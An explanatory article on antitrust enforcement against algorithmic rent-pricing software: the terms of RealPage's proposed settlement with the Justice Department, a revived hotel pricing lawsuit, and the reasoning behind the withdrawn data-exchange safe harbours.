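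In November 2025 RealPage agreed to a proposed settlement with the Justice Department, without admitting liability or paying a fine. It lets RealPage keep selling software that recommends rents, but changes the data behind it:

- The software may not use competitors' current non-public data to recommend rents.
- RealPage may train its models on non-public lease data only if they are at least 12 months old.
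- The models may not use such data to estimate price differences between areas smaller than a state.
- RealPage must remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' rents.
- It must stop surveying landlords for sensitive information and accept a court-appointed monitor.

Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that the Justice Department reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord between July and September 2026. In the same period, a federal court let a group of states continue their claims against RealPage and three landlords, and the District of Columbia reached more settlements in a separate case.

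A case about hotels in Atlantic City gives a clearer idea of which information sharing courts may find illegal. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit that accused competing hotels of using the same pricing platform. The court found the allegations sufficient because, according to the lawsuit, the hotels had supplied current non-public prices and occupancy figures, knew that their competitors were doing the same, and followed the platform's recommendations very often. The court decided only that the lawsuit could proceed, not whether the allegations were true.

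### What makes an exchange safer

US companies used to have a fairly clear guide to which exchanges were safe. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, the two national competition agencies, issued it in 1996 for health care, but other industries relied on it too. The agencies said they would not normally challenge a survey of prices or costs if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each published figure combined reports from at least five providers. No provider could account for more than a quarter of a figure, and it had to be impossible to work out what any one provider had reported.

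Combining reports makes it harder to catch a firm that cuts its prices. If the two landlords in the example received only their average rent, the one charging $2,000 could see the average drop to $1,800 and work out that the other was charging $1,600. If a hundred landlords reported, the same $400 cut would lower the average by just $4, which could easily be ordinary variation.

Even a year's delay in sharing data might not stop landlords from coordinating. The landlord who undercuts gains $8,000 a month until the other finds out, then loses $7,500 a month if both go back to competing for good. Undercutting doesn't pay if the landlord values a dollar received after the delay at 52 cents or more today, and most businesses value next year's income more highly than that. But a delay does make it harder for landlords to agree on a rent in the first place, because old data are less useful for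 setting this week's rents.

It also matters whether customers can see the data. EU guidelines from 2023 treat information as genuinely public only if customers and competitors can get it equally easily. RealPage gave its data only to the landlords' side. If tenants could see what their neighbours had agreed to pay, they could use that information to bargain or to find a cheaper building. Publishing the data makes an exchange safer, but landlords can still use it to watch each other.

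The US agencies withdrew the 1996 guide in 2023. In December 2024 they also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, from 2000. They were working on new guidelines in July 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked antitrust experts what these should cover. Several wanted the safe harbours back, and one singled out the 1996 guide. Others asked how the agencies view pricing algorithms and outside vendors that hold data from several competitors. Justice Department official Daniel Glad gave a partial answer in September. According to Morrison Foerster, he told companies to know what data go into their pricing tools, where the results go, and whether the tools pool competitors' non-public information.
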